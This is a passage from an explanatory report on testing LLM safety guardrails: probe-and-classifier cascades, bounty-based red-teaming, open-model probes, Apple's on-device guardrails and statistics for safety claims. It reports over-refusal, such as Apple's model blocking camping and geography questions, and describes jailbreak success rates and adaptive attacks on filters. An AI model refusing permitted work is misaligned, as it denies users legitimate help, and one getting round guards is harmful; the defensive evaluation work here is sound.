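| Student asks how a toxin affects nerves | 3 | −4 | −0.15 | Allowed |
| User asks how to produce the toxin | 3 | 1 | 2.10 | Refused |

The student's score is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.15, which corresponds to a probability of 0.46. The system would have refused if it averaged probabilities instead of logits, because the two scores would be 0.95 and 0.02, with a weighted average of 0.53. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, while logits keep growing in magnitude as a model's confidence increases, so averaging logits gives more influence to a classifier with very high confidence.

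The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. On real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of all exchanges. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner also checks texts selected by classifiers that use less compute. Those classifiers select texts by subject, whereas Anthropic trained its probe to detect harmful exchanges directly.

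Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared them on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. The probe's and classifier's scores agreed less than those of two guard models did. The probe alone stopped almost as many attacks as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless science questions.

### Training a probe without marking where harm begins

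Anthropic's labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe must score every token. To handle this, HaloGuard's developers marked where harm begins in each response. Cunningham and colleagues instead changed how much each token counts in training.

They first average the probe's logits over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot raise an alarm alone. They then weight the error at each token t by

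vₜ = e^(sₜ) / (sum of e^s over all the tokens)

where sₜ is the averaged score. Suppose a harmful exchange has averaged scores of −3, 0 and 3 at three points. The weights are 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. The first point, where the text is still harmless, hardly counts, so training does not push the probe to call it harmful. If a harmless exchange has the same three scores, the false alarm at the third point gets 95% of the weight, and training corrects it strongly.

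Averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most. A probe that read every layer reduced it to about 1.4% on the recorded attacks, while probes that read fewer layers did worse.

### Refusals, cost and serious weaknesses

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four successive guardrail designs, with rewards of up to $35,000. The team counted a weakness as serious if a single attack method got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Figures in the cost column are relative to the oldest design, which is set at 100.

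| Design | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses | Test queries | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and response guards | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

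The saving in computation is large and easy to believe, since the more compute-intensive classifier now reads only one exchange in 18. The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries. If the newest design were as weak as the oldest, we would expect them to find 3.7, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. If it were as weak as the design just before it, one is about what we would expect. Anthropic also changed the guarded model, half of the questions and the rewards between campaigns, so the designs were not tested under the same conditions.

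The probe also explains little of the fall in refusals from 0.38 points to 0.05%. Anthropic's later build of the two-guard design already refused only 0.073%, and the two middle designs refused less than the newest one. The 0.05% comes from a month of *shadow deployment* in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. That figure includes correct refusals as well as wrong ones, so the share of traffic wrongly refused must be lower.

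Testers found no universal jailbreak in the newest design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Bounty hunters found none in the preceding design either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so a clean result depends partly on who does the testing. Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the surrounding software worked as jailbreaks during development, much like the 128-token fault of 2025 and the mismatched label in indepth.dev's tutorial.

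The system also covers a narrow field, whereas SafeShield is designed to catch every kind of harm. SafeShield's test set also had far more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic does. For both reasons, the system's 0.05% refusal rate is not directly comparable with SafeShield's 10.5% refusal rate on harmless test prompts.

### Probes on open-weight models

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can read its activations, as Anthropic and Google can with their own models, but customers of a hosted service can't. Google describes its work on probes, which use these activations, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The paper reviews earlier research and concludes that probes often detect problems sooner and with less compute than classifiers that read text. One of the studies it cites, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), had already combined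 probes with slower classifiers, though its probes produced one result per text instead of a running score.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) trained probes on several open models to read the first few tokens of a response, before any harmful content appears. If such a probe only measured whether the model was about to refuse, any attack that suppressed the refusal would also stop the probe from working. To check for this, the study compared the probe's weights with the direction in the activations that controls refusal. The absolute value of the cosine between them was below 0.04 on six of seven models and 0.11 on Gemma 2. These values are so close to 0 that the probes must have been using information other than the refusal direction.

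A probe that relies on the refusal direction can fail badly when inputs are deliberately altered. *SteeringFrames* (2026) tested one on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that also reads images. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the probe ranked them correctly 99% of the time, but this fell to 55% on altered inputs, barely better than guessing. Probes built for the particular alteration caught 91% to 100% of cases with 5% false alarms. An operator can therefore defend against a known attack of this kind, but could not have predicted the original probe's weakness from its score on ordinary requests.

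Probes may also be poor at distinguishing dangerous requests from legitimate ones on the same subject. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) argues that probes detect risk but should not be used to judge context. Anthropic's extra false alarms on science questions also suggest this, and are a good reason to use probes to escalate exchanges but not to refuse them.

To build a probe, a local operator needs labelled exchanges, a runtime that exposes activations and a set of harmless conversations for choosing the threshold. Ollama's ordinary interface returns only text, so the operator would have to use a lower-level library. Storing the activations can also take a lot of disk space. A typical 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, which is about 260 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, so a thousand exchanges of 500 tokens would take about 130 gigabytes. Anthropic's team instead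 recomputed the activations during training, which was faster than storing them.

A probe's weights fit only one model, so an operator who switches from Llama to Qwen has to train a new probe, but could keep SafeShield's rules or a separate guard model. Quantisation also shifts the model's activations, so operators should train and test the probe on the exact model file they will run.

### Apple's guardrails on a phone

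Since version 26 of its operating systems, Apple has let app developers use the language model built into its devices, which has about 3 billion parameters. Newton, the validator with 14 categories of attack, is meant to protect this model. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* describes the model's built-in guardrails as controls that flag sensitive content in its input and output. According to Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), they check the app's instructions, the user's prompt and any tool calls, and then the answer. If they block something, the app receives an error, and the developer has to decide what the app shows the user.

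*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes the work behind Apple's guardrails. Apple keeps a list of sensitive content with 6 categories and 58 subcategories. It trains guard models to intercept harmful prompts, with extra data for each language, and has people attack its features to find risks specific to each region. When these testers find a new problem, Apple may add terms to an overrides list while it works on a fix for a later version of the model. For instance, a slur on that list can stop the device from generating a custom emoji. Like llm-fw, Apple uses a phrase list, but as a patch over trained guard models. In June 2026, Apple described much the same process for its current models, with native speakers refining the attacks.

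Apple tells app developers that they remain responsible for how they use the model. A recipe app might need an allergy warning, because the built-in guardrails cannot detect that a bagel recipe with nuts is dangerous for a particular user. A trivia game might need a list of banned topics or its own classifier.

The main documented complaint is over-blocking. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer reported that more than half of an app's prompts about camping failed, including some about purifying water. Another found that a test version blocked the question "What is the capital of France?" but answered the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The next test version fixed this. Apple's staff apologised, asked for examples and pointed to a setting that turns the guardrails off when an app only transforms existing text, such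 as by summarising a news article.

Apple's *What’s new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) reports that version 26.4 reduced false positives and promises further improvements in version 27. Complaints have continued:

- In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer reports that the guardrails blocked a snooker player's name. The relaxed setting did not help because it works only for plain text, and the app needed structured data.
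- In a *Foundation Models* thread, the developer of a health app found that a test version of iOS 27 refused every prompt that had worked before. The guardrail passed the prompts, but the updated model itself declined them.

Forum threads attract people with problems, so they can't show how common false alarms are. The safety section of Apple's 2025 report describes the testing but gives neither a recall nor a false positive rate. AIProxyGuard, a small project, published both, so operators have more information about its error rates than about Apple's.

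Fox News reported that independent researchers at RSAC Research got past the guardrails on Apple's on-device model in 76 of 100 tests and told Apple in October 2025. According to RSAC, Apple strengthened the guardrails in version 26.4. The 76% success rate therefore applies to an older version, and 100 tests of one kind of attack are weak evidence about other kinds.

Apple's system runs locally, but Apple controls much of the machine. An iPhone owner can't edit the guard models or the overrides list. According to a post in the forum's *Foundation Models* section, an app developer can relax the guardrails on the device but not on Apple's larger server model, which has no such setting. Apple's protection covers only the use of its own model, so a Mac owner can install Ollama and run a different model with no guardrail.

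### Which gaps can money or time close?

The table compares a typical prototype with a hosted production system such as Anthropic's.

| | Prototype | Hosted production system | Can money or time close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for setting thresholds | Often a few dozen prompts | Public conversations, then a month of real traffic | Largely |
| Adversarial testing | Usually by the developer | 1,736 hours by paid outsiders | Yes |
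| Repair after a failure | Each operator installs a new version | The provider updates its servers | Partly |
| Monitoring across conversations | Rare | Records for each account | Only within one operator's system |
| Account suspension | None | The provider can cut off access | Only for users without control of the machine |
| Staff | One person or a small team | Specialists for each part | Yes |
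| Control of the machine | The operator | The provider | No |

Anthropic first set its classifiers' thresholds so that they refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Any hobby developer could do the same. The second step, a trial on real traffic, is harder on a small scale because refusals are rare. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a person who sends 50 prompts a day would see one refusal every 40 days on average, while an office of 200 such people would see about five a day. Such an office could use LiteLLM's logging-only mode to run a shadow deployment, in which the classifier checks real traffic without blocking it.

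Hardware limits what a good threshold can achieve. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production team that needed a verdict within 100 milliseconds. Network delays made hosted models too slow, so the team tested local Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The smaller models could reject unwanted requests about as well as the larger ones, but they also blocked many more legitimate requests. An operator with a small computer may have to accept those false alarms or buy a more powerful machine.

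**Adversarial testing.** The 1,736 hours equal about 43 working weeks for one person. A volunteer project can't easily pay for that, but it could offer a small reward or have an AI agent attack the filter, as Tether's developers did. Anthropic found that testers did better work when they received sample questions and the grading criteria, which a volunteer project could also provide at little cost.

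Prototypes and production systems differ in how fixes reach users. Anthropic can change a classifier on its servers, and every customer gets the new version at once. Apple has to send out a system update. The developer of a free filter can publish a fix within hours but can't make anyone install it, and may never hear of the failure because prompts stay on the operators' machines. Automatic updates and an easy way to report errors would help, but updates can't reach operators who work offline or decline them, and reports require users to share some of the text they chose local deployment to protect.

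**Monitoring and suspension.** A provider can notice that one account has tried forty versions of the same forbidden question. Anthropic used such records in its tests to count only the queries of users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. SafeShield treats each request separately, but a school or company that requires a login could easily add a count of blocked requests per user and use it to suspend a pupil or employee. It couldn't connect those requests with the ones the same person sends to a model at home. Suspension also has little effect on someone who can download the model, and it doesn't apply to a person running a model alone.

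Most prototypes depend on one developer, who may lose interest, whereas *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors. Fourteen of them worked on the software that runs the probes and classifiers, where the team found that bugs can act as jailbreaks. A larger staff doesn't ensure that anyone independent checks its decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published risk policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audits. The study rated written policies, which may differ from practice, and did not test any classifier. Its results are still a reason not to assume that outsiders have checked a guardrail because a large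 company made it.

A local operator can switch the guardrail off, however large its developer's budget. Local deployment also helps an attacker who only wants to study the guardrail. Anthropic's testers needed 198,000 queries to find one serious weakness, and the company could log every query. Someone with a copy of a local filter that takes 100 milliseconds per check could test as many prompts in five and a half hours without anyone else knowing.

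## Testing a safety claim: rates, samples and independent test data

Nobody can test the claim "this layer is safe", because no result would contradict it. One person might call a filter safe if it catches 95 of 100 attacks, and another might not. A testable claim gives a rate for a particular mistake under stated conditions, so a measurement can show it is false.

### Writing a claim that a test could refute

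Suppose a school runs a homework helper on its own server, with a guard model in front of it. A testable claim about that system has five parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version 3 of the school's written rules on self-harm |
| Error rates | The guard misses at most 5% of messages that break the rules and blocks at most 1% of the others |
| Population of uses | English messages that pupils aged 12 to 16 type during term |
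| Opponent | A pupil who can send 50 messages a day but cannot see or change the guard |
| Versions and settings | The exact files of the chat model and the guard, the prompt template, the threshold and the runtime version |

If the school changes any row, it is making a new claim, and its old test results may not apply.

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, written for developers of the most capable models, starts similarly. Developers turn a usage rule into a requirement for their safeguards and state their assumptions and which attackers they have in mind. They then list the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments and decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

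It is easy to leave the opponent out of a safety claim. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, which makes a good checklist for this row. The school's claim covers pupils who can only type to the model, not an administrator who can turn the guard off.

The last row matters because a guard's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the prompt template. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts and reran five of them with seven prompt templates. The accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template, while that of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard stayed within one percentage point.

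Even the test program can change the result. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guard for Russian and English with 0.6 billion parameters. On the same 945 responses, the guard wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe responses in one test program, with an F1 of 0.76, and 4.3% in another, with an F1 of 0.67.

### What a clean result can rule out

The synthetic-life-charter prototype comes with 73 tests. Suppose that these were 73 harmful prompts drawn at random from real use, and that the filter caught them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 73 catches in a row is (1 − p)⁷³. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

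(1 − p)⁷³ = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/73) ≈ 0.040. A filter that misses one harmful prompt in 25 would therefore pass this test about once in 20 tries. At 95% confidence, the clean result rules out failure rates above about 4.0%, but not lower ones.

A quick approximation for a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of tests. The exact formula gives these sample sizes:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
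|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When a test has some failures, the calculation is similar. One of 400 HarmBench requests succeeded against SafeShield, a measured rate of 0.25%. To find the upper end of a 95% interval, we look for the rate at which one success or none would occur 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ + 400p(1 − p)³⁹⁹ = 0.025

The solution is p ≈ 0.014, so the result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.4%, more than five times the measured one. This calculation uses 2.5% instead of 5% because the other 2.5% goes to the lower end of the interval. The one-sided method used for the 73 tests would give an upper limit of 1.2%. Both limits are far below the 15.75% success rate against Qwen alone, so the test is good evidence that SafeShield helps on this kind of prompt, but weaker evidence that attacks succeed only once in 400 tries.

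### Random and independent tests

Both calculations assume that each test is a random, independent draw from the population in the claim. Hand-picked prompts break this assumption. Developers tend to think of the attacks they wrote the filter to stop, which makes the filter look better than it is. Deliberately picking the hardest cases makes it look worse. The formula still gives 4.0% for 73 clean tests when the prompts are hand-picked, but that figure doesn't apply to the prompts that users will send.

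The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy, which developers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is less certain because a different selection of questions might have given a different score. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. SafeShield's 1.4% limit is a claim about the wider population. It applies at most to requests like those in HarmBench, and only if the 400 requests tested are a fair sample of them.

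Tests are not independent when they are near-copies of one another. Suppose a developer runs 40 harmful prompts ten times each and gets no failures in 400 runs. If the runs were independent, the result would rule out failure rates above about 0.7%. But a filter built from fixed rules gives the same verdict on a prompt every time, so the developer has in effect run only 40 tests, which rule out only failure rates above 7.2%. Translations or rewordings of one attack cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

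An operator can draw a random sample from the system's own logs if users have agreed to that. This works well for measuring false positives because most logged prompts are harmless. If the guard blocks 30 of 3,000 randomly chosen harmless prompts, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 1.4%. Random sampling is less useful for measuring recall because harmful prompts may be rare. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a sample of 300 contains only about three harmful ones. The operator will usually have to measure recall on a separate collection, which may not match local use.

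### From error rates to blocked prompts

SafeShield blocked 88.0% of the harmful prompts and 10.5% of the harmless ones in its test on Anthropic's data. Suppose those rates held for an operator whose users send 10,000 prompts, of which 1% are harmful:

- Correct blocks: 100 × 0.880 = 88
- Wrong blocks: 9,900 × 0.105 ≈ 1,040

The guardrail blocks about 12 harmless prompts for every harmful one. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the blocks to be correct.

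The estimate of 1,040 wrong blocks is uncertain. The 10.5% rate behind it comes from 21 wrong blocks in 200 harmless prompts, so its 95% interval is about 7% to 15.5%, which gives about 690 to 1,540 wrong blocks. The choice of prompts could matter more than this sampling error. SafeShield's test contained many borderline prompts, so an operator whose users mostly ask about recipes would probably see far fewer wrong blocks.

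### Test data that the guard has already seen

A guard can score well on a test because its training data included the answers. Oblakov and colleagues looked for this in their own product. They compared HiveTraceGuard-Pro with 14 other guards and flagged the scores that leaked test data could have affected. Five of the flags are on their own guard:

| Test set | Share also found in its training data | HiveTraceGuard-Pro's score |
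|---|---:|---:|
| Russian prompt injections | at least 27.1% | recall 99.9% |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 0.82 |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | recall 80% |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 0.51 |
| English prompt injections | 0.07% | recall 88% |

The Russian result was the highest of the 15 guards, with 4 misses in 4,417 attacks, but the team had taken training data from the same collection as the test. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard had the best score on the Aegis prompts (0.87), which is also flagged because NVIDIA built part of the guard's training data from Aegis.

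The team's procedure for removing test items from the training data covered only four internal test sets, which did not include the Russian injections. Aegis was covered, but a fifth of its prompts remained in the training data, partly because some stages removed only exact copies or texts with more than half their word sequences in common.

Removing the overlapping items had little effect on the guard's scores. F1 on Aegis stayed at 0.82, and recall on S-Eval fell from 80.6% to 78.4%. This suggests that simple memorisation did not inflate the scores much. However, the remaining items may closely resemble ones the guard had seen, and Oblakov and colleagues do not treat the 99.9% as an independent estimate. Their search also compared word sequences only within one language, so it could miss overlap in the English injections, which are translations of the Russian ones. Scores without a flag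 may also be affected by overlap, because the team searched only its own training data.

Other developers have used different checks:

- *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) looked for sequences of ten words that occur in both the training and test data of its agent guard, and found none. This rules out copying but not paraphrase.
- *StepGuard* (2026) compared embeddings, which can reveal paraphrases. Its developers also retrained the guard without the examples whose tools closely resembled those in the tests, and its scores did not fall systematically.
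- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests placing random strings in test items and checking whether a model can complete them, or using test data newer than the model.

Most operators cannot search a guard's training data, so new test prompts are the practical choice.

### Public prompts and new ones

Young tried this with 145 newly written prompts and about 1,300 from public collections. Every guard with a published comparison was less accurate on the new prompts. Among the 8-billion-parameter guards, Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

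Those two drops have different causes. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that rarely blocks anything, such as Llama Guard 3, would score lower on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both. By the published rates, Llama Guard 3 caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its recall hardly changed. Qwen3Guard's recall, however, fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

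Leaked data could explain Qwen3Guard's drop, but Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts may have been harder, since Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed. Young also proposes ranking guards by how little their accuracy falls. That could reward a bad guard, since one that guessed at random would have no drop. The smallest drop in the study, 6.5 points, belonged to a version of Granite Guardian that scored 56.2% on the public prompts and 49.7% on the new ones.

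### Tuning on the test set

Developers can also leak test data without training on it if they run the same test repeatedly and keep whatever scores best. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists this as one of three ways test information reaches a model, along with shared sources and near-duplicates.

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a filter on the same 100 harmful prompts, and every version has a true recall of 80%. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about four points, so the best of the 20 will typically score about 87%. If the developer publishes that version with its score, the reported recall will be about seven points too high. llm-fw's perfect result has the same weakness because it was measured on the collection used for tuning.

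The usual remedy is to divide the data before starting. The developer trains on one part, compares versions on a second, and uses the third once, after the last change. Oblakov and colleagues did this with 156 Russian conversations. They admit that three other test sets influenced their decisions and that they did not record how often they used them.

On the reserved set, the guard caught 142 of 156 attacks (91%) but wrongly flagged 40 of 71 safe replies (56.3%), compared with 4.3% of safe replies on the main development set. Tuning probably explains only part of the difference, because the safe replies in the reserved set continue a role-play that began with a jailbreak attempt, a style that may have been rare in the guard's training data. The result still matters to an operator, who could easily have relied on the 4.3% figure. The reserved requests were all attacks, so they can't be used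 to measure a false positive rate for prompts.

Another solution is for someone other than the developer to hold the test data. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with models that read images as well as text, not with guardrails.

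### When the judge is wrong

Reading thousands of responses takes people a long time, so many tests use a language model to decide whether each response is harmful. The judge's own errors then become part of the result. If the true attack success rate is p, the judge recognises a share s of the harmful responses, and it wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, then the measured rate is

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

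Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses are harmful, and the judge correctly flags 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. It flags 90 harmful responses and 198 safe ones, so the measured rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. The overstatement is proportionally largest when harmful responses are rare. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 400 would, through those errors alone, report about as many harmful responses as SafeShield's HarmBench test recorded.

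If people have measured s and f, the developer can correct the result:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true rate. To estimate s and f, people should label a random sample of responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. They should check responses the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because otherwise they won't find the harmful responses it missed.

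Using several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, as language models may because they learn from similar text. If three judges each made independent mistakes 10% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, scored 18 guards against labels set by a majority vote of three models. People decided a label only when no model in the majority had quoted a passage that was actually in the text, so nobody corrected a wrong majority label if at least one of those models had quoted a real passage.

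In that comparison, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 0.87 on prompts, compared with 0.38 in Harsh and colleagues' test. The two tests used different prompts, policies and labels, so judge errors may explain little of the gap. But neither score would be much use unless readers knew who or what decided the right answers. Human labels are imperfect too. Oblakov and colleagues cite agreement of about 74% among the people who labelled Aegis.

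Some scoring errors are simpler. In Young's test, a 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian correctly rejected 49.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly allowed 12.5%. The rest presumably got no readable verdict, since some guards answered the prompt instead of classifying it. The guard's recall depends on how a tester counts those cases:

| Treatment of unreadable verdicts | Recall |
|---|---:|
| Count as misses (as in a fail-open system) | 50% |
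| Leave out of the test | 80% |
| Count as blocks (as in a fail-closed system) | 88% |

Young counts them as errors in the headline figures, while Oblakov and colleagues leave them out. An operator should count them according to what the installed program does.

### What the guardrail adds

An attack success rate measures the model and the guardrail together, so a low rate may be mostly due to the model. A tester should therefore run the same prompts with and without the guardrail and count how many outcomes change. The prompts should include harmless ones, since a guardrail can also turn good answers into refusals.

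A guard that blocks everything is another useful comparison, even on tests that include harmless prompts. Oblakov and colleagues tested guards on XSafety, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts, and found that the guard with the highest F1 score, 0.96, wrongly blocked every harmless prompt. Among guards with false positive rates below 95%, the best F1 score was about 0.68.

For a guard built by further training, the original model is a fair baseline. Oblakov and colleagues instructed the original Qwen3-0.6B to act as a guard, and it missed 87% of the harmful Aegis prompts. Their trained guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, missed 21%. Most of the improvement probably comes from training, but the team also changed the instructions and part of the scoring, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

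A developer can find out which parts of a layered system stop attacks by removing one component at a time and repeating the test. If two checks catch the same attacks, removing either one won't change the result, but removing both can let many of those attacks through. The tester should therefore also remove components in pairs, as SafeShield's developers did.

Each comparison should change only one thing. After HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers corrected a mismatch between how they disguised text in training and in testing, the share of disguised requests the guard missed fell from 67.5% to 12.5%. They had also changed the mix of training data, so they do not claim that the correction alone caused the fall.

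### Opponents who adapt

All the tests described so far use prompts that someone wrote before seeing the system. An attacker can try a prompt, look at the result and change the next one. In *adaptive testing*, people or programs that know the defence adjust to it in this way. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers state that they did not test adaptive attacks, although anyone can download the guard and try such attacks on it.

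Fixed test sets overstate protection against such an opponent for two reasons. The first is repetition. If each attempt has a 0.25% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9975ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 22% |
| 400 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 92% |

A program that tries ten prompts a second would make 1,000 attempts in under two minutes. Real attempts are not independent. If a filter blocks one version of an attack, it may block all similar ones, which would make the attacker's chances lower than those in the table.

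The second reason is that attackers choose their prompts. A test set measures a guard's average performance, but an attacker looks for the kind of prompt the guard handles worst and sends more of that kind. A guard with 99% recall on average could have 20% recall on a narrow category that makes up 1% of the test. The average would barely show this weakness, and an attacker who found it could succeed four times out of five.

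Young cites studies in which adaptive attackers succeeded nearly every time against leading models trained to refuse. These results show that a model can score well on a fixed test and still have almost no resistance to a determined attacker. The studies tested the models' own refusals, so a system with a separate guardrail may not fail as often.

In an adaptive test, the tester should record how many attempts and hours the attackers had, what they knew, which verdicts they could see and what counted as success. For a local guard with public weights, it is safest to assume that attackers have a copy. If the safety claim covers people who can also modify the main model, the test has to include modified versions of it. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the real risks of open-weight models.

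After a developer repairs the weaknesses that attackers found, those attacks become another fixed test set. Rerunning them can show whether an old fault has returned, but testing whether the repaired system resists an adaptive attacker requires new attempts. Even if all of these fail, the result applies only to that attacker and that amount of effort. A formal proof can cover every possible attempt, but only under the proof's rules and assumptions.

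### Tools for repeating a test

Comparing several guards usually means writing a separate program for each, because they expect different templates and return different kinds of verdict. This is tedious, and a mistake in the template can change the result, as ShieldGemma's range of 20 points shows. According to *Introducing any-guardrail*, Mozilla.ai's free library any-guardrail prepares the text for each guard, runs the guard and converts the output into a common format. The user creates a guardrail by name, passes text to its `validate` function and reads the result from the `valid` field. To test another guard, the user changes the name and any settings it requires.

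The operator can then run the same file of prompts through each candidate and save every verdict to see which prompts two guards disagree about. But a common format does not give the guards the same definition of harm. Mozilla.ai notes that a guard may perform badly because its categories do not match the deployment or because real text differs from its training data. The library does not supply a representative sample or determine which verdicts are right.

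The library, the guard's weights and the runtime can all change between runs, so the operator should save their versions with the results, along with the threshold and any random seed, to make the test easier to repeat. If the guard's output varies, the operator should run each prompt several times and report how often the verdict changes, without counting the extra runs as new prompts.

### Official guidance

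Government institutes have published a lot about testing AI since 2025, but much of it concerns what models can do rather than how well safeguards hold up. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft, describes practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. It covers automated benchmarks in general, but an operator could follow the same three steps to test a guardrail.

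NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing from its July 2026 document on best practices, even automated tests of whether a model refuses. The document also excludes tests of agents and refers readers to other guidance for those. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November draft, covers how much AI systems increase what people can do, which is a different question from how well a filter works.

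UK AISI's principles are therefore the closest match, although the institute wrote them before February 2025 and for companies with far more staff than a hobby project. It has since published an example of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes it as a way to connect safeguard test results to a deployment decision.

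A small project can adopt the most useful parts with few resources. It can write down the requirement and the opponent before testing, ask someone outside the project to gather or check the evidence, and set a date for the next test. UK AISI recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks appear after a system is released. For a local operator, a new model file, quantisation, prompt template or threshold is also a reason to repeat the test.

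## How outsiders can review and check a safety layer

UK AISI advises developers to have an outsider check the evidence, which is easier for a company that can hire a testing firm. Someone who writes a filter at home usually has to post it publicly and hope that a qualified person reads it.

### Where independent developers can get review now

Developer forums are the easiest place to start. Newton's developer posted on Apple's forum, and the safety kernel's developer posted on Google's. Readers there know the platform and can spot a misused function, but most come for help with their own programs. The most useful reply to any of these projects was on Hugging Face's forum, where someone asked for the Bidirectional LLM Firewall's exact versions and raw results, but it only listed what a review would need.

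On a code repository such as GitHub, outsiders can read the code, run it and report faults. But reviewing their contributions takes time, and some projects now restrict AI-written ones. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a proposal for the compiler project LLVM, would require a person to check AI output before submitting it, because otherwise the maintainers have to do the checking. The proposal also covers reports of security flaws. The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared collection of browser tests, allows AI-assisted code but asks people to write their own bug descriptions and replies, and to label and collapse any AI text.

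Preprint sites provide a fixed copy that others can cite, but they don't test whether a filter works. Zenodo accepts almost any research file. The larger site arXiv now requires first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author, according to The Next Web. It also bans authors for a year if a paper contains clear proof that they didn't check a language model's output. Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave 404 Media examples of such proof, including invented references and a leftover note telling the author to fill a table with "the real numbers from your experiments". The main objection to the ban is in the headline of a Times Higher Education article, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. A careful author can still invent a table without leaving such evidence in the paper.

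LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum have more readers who know AI safety research, so a developer is more likely to get a useful objection there. Both have also had to decide how to handle a large number of AI-written posts.

### How LessWrong and the EA Forum treat AI-written text

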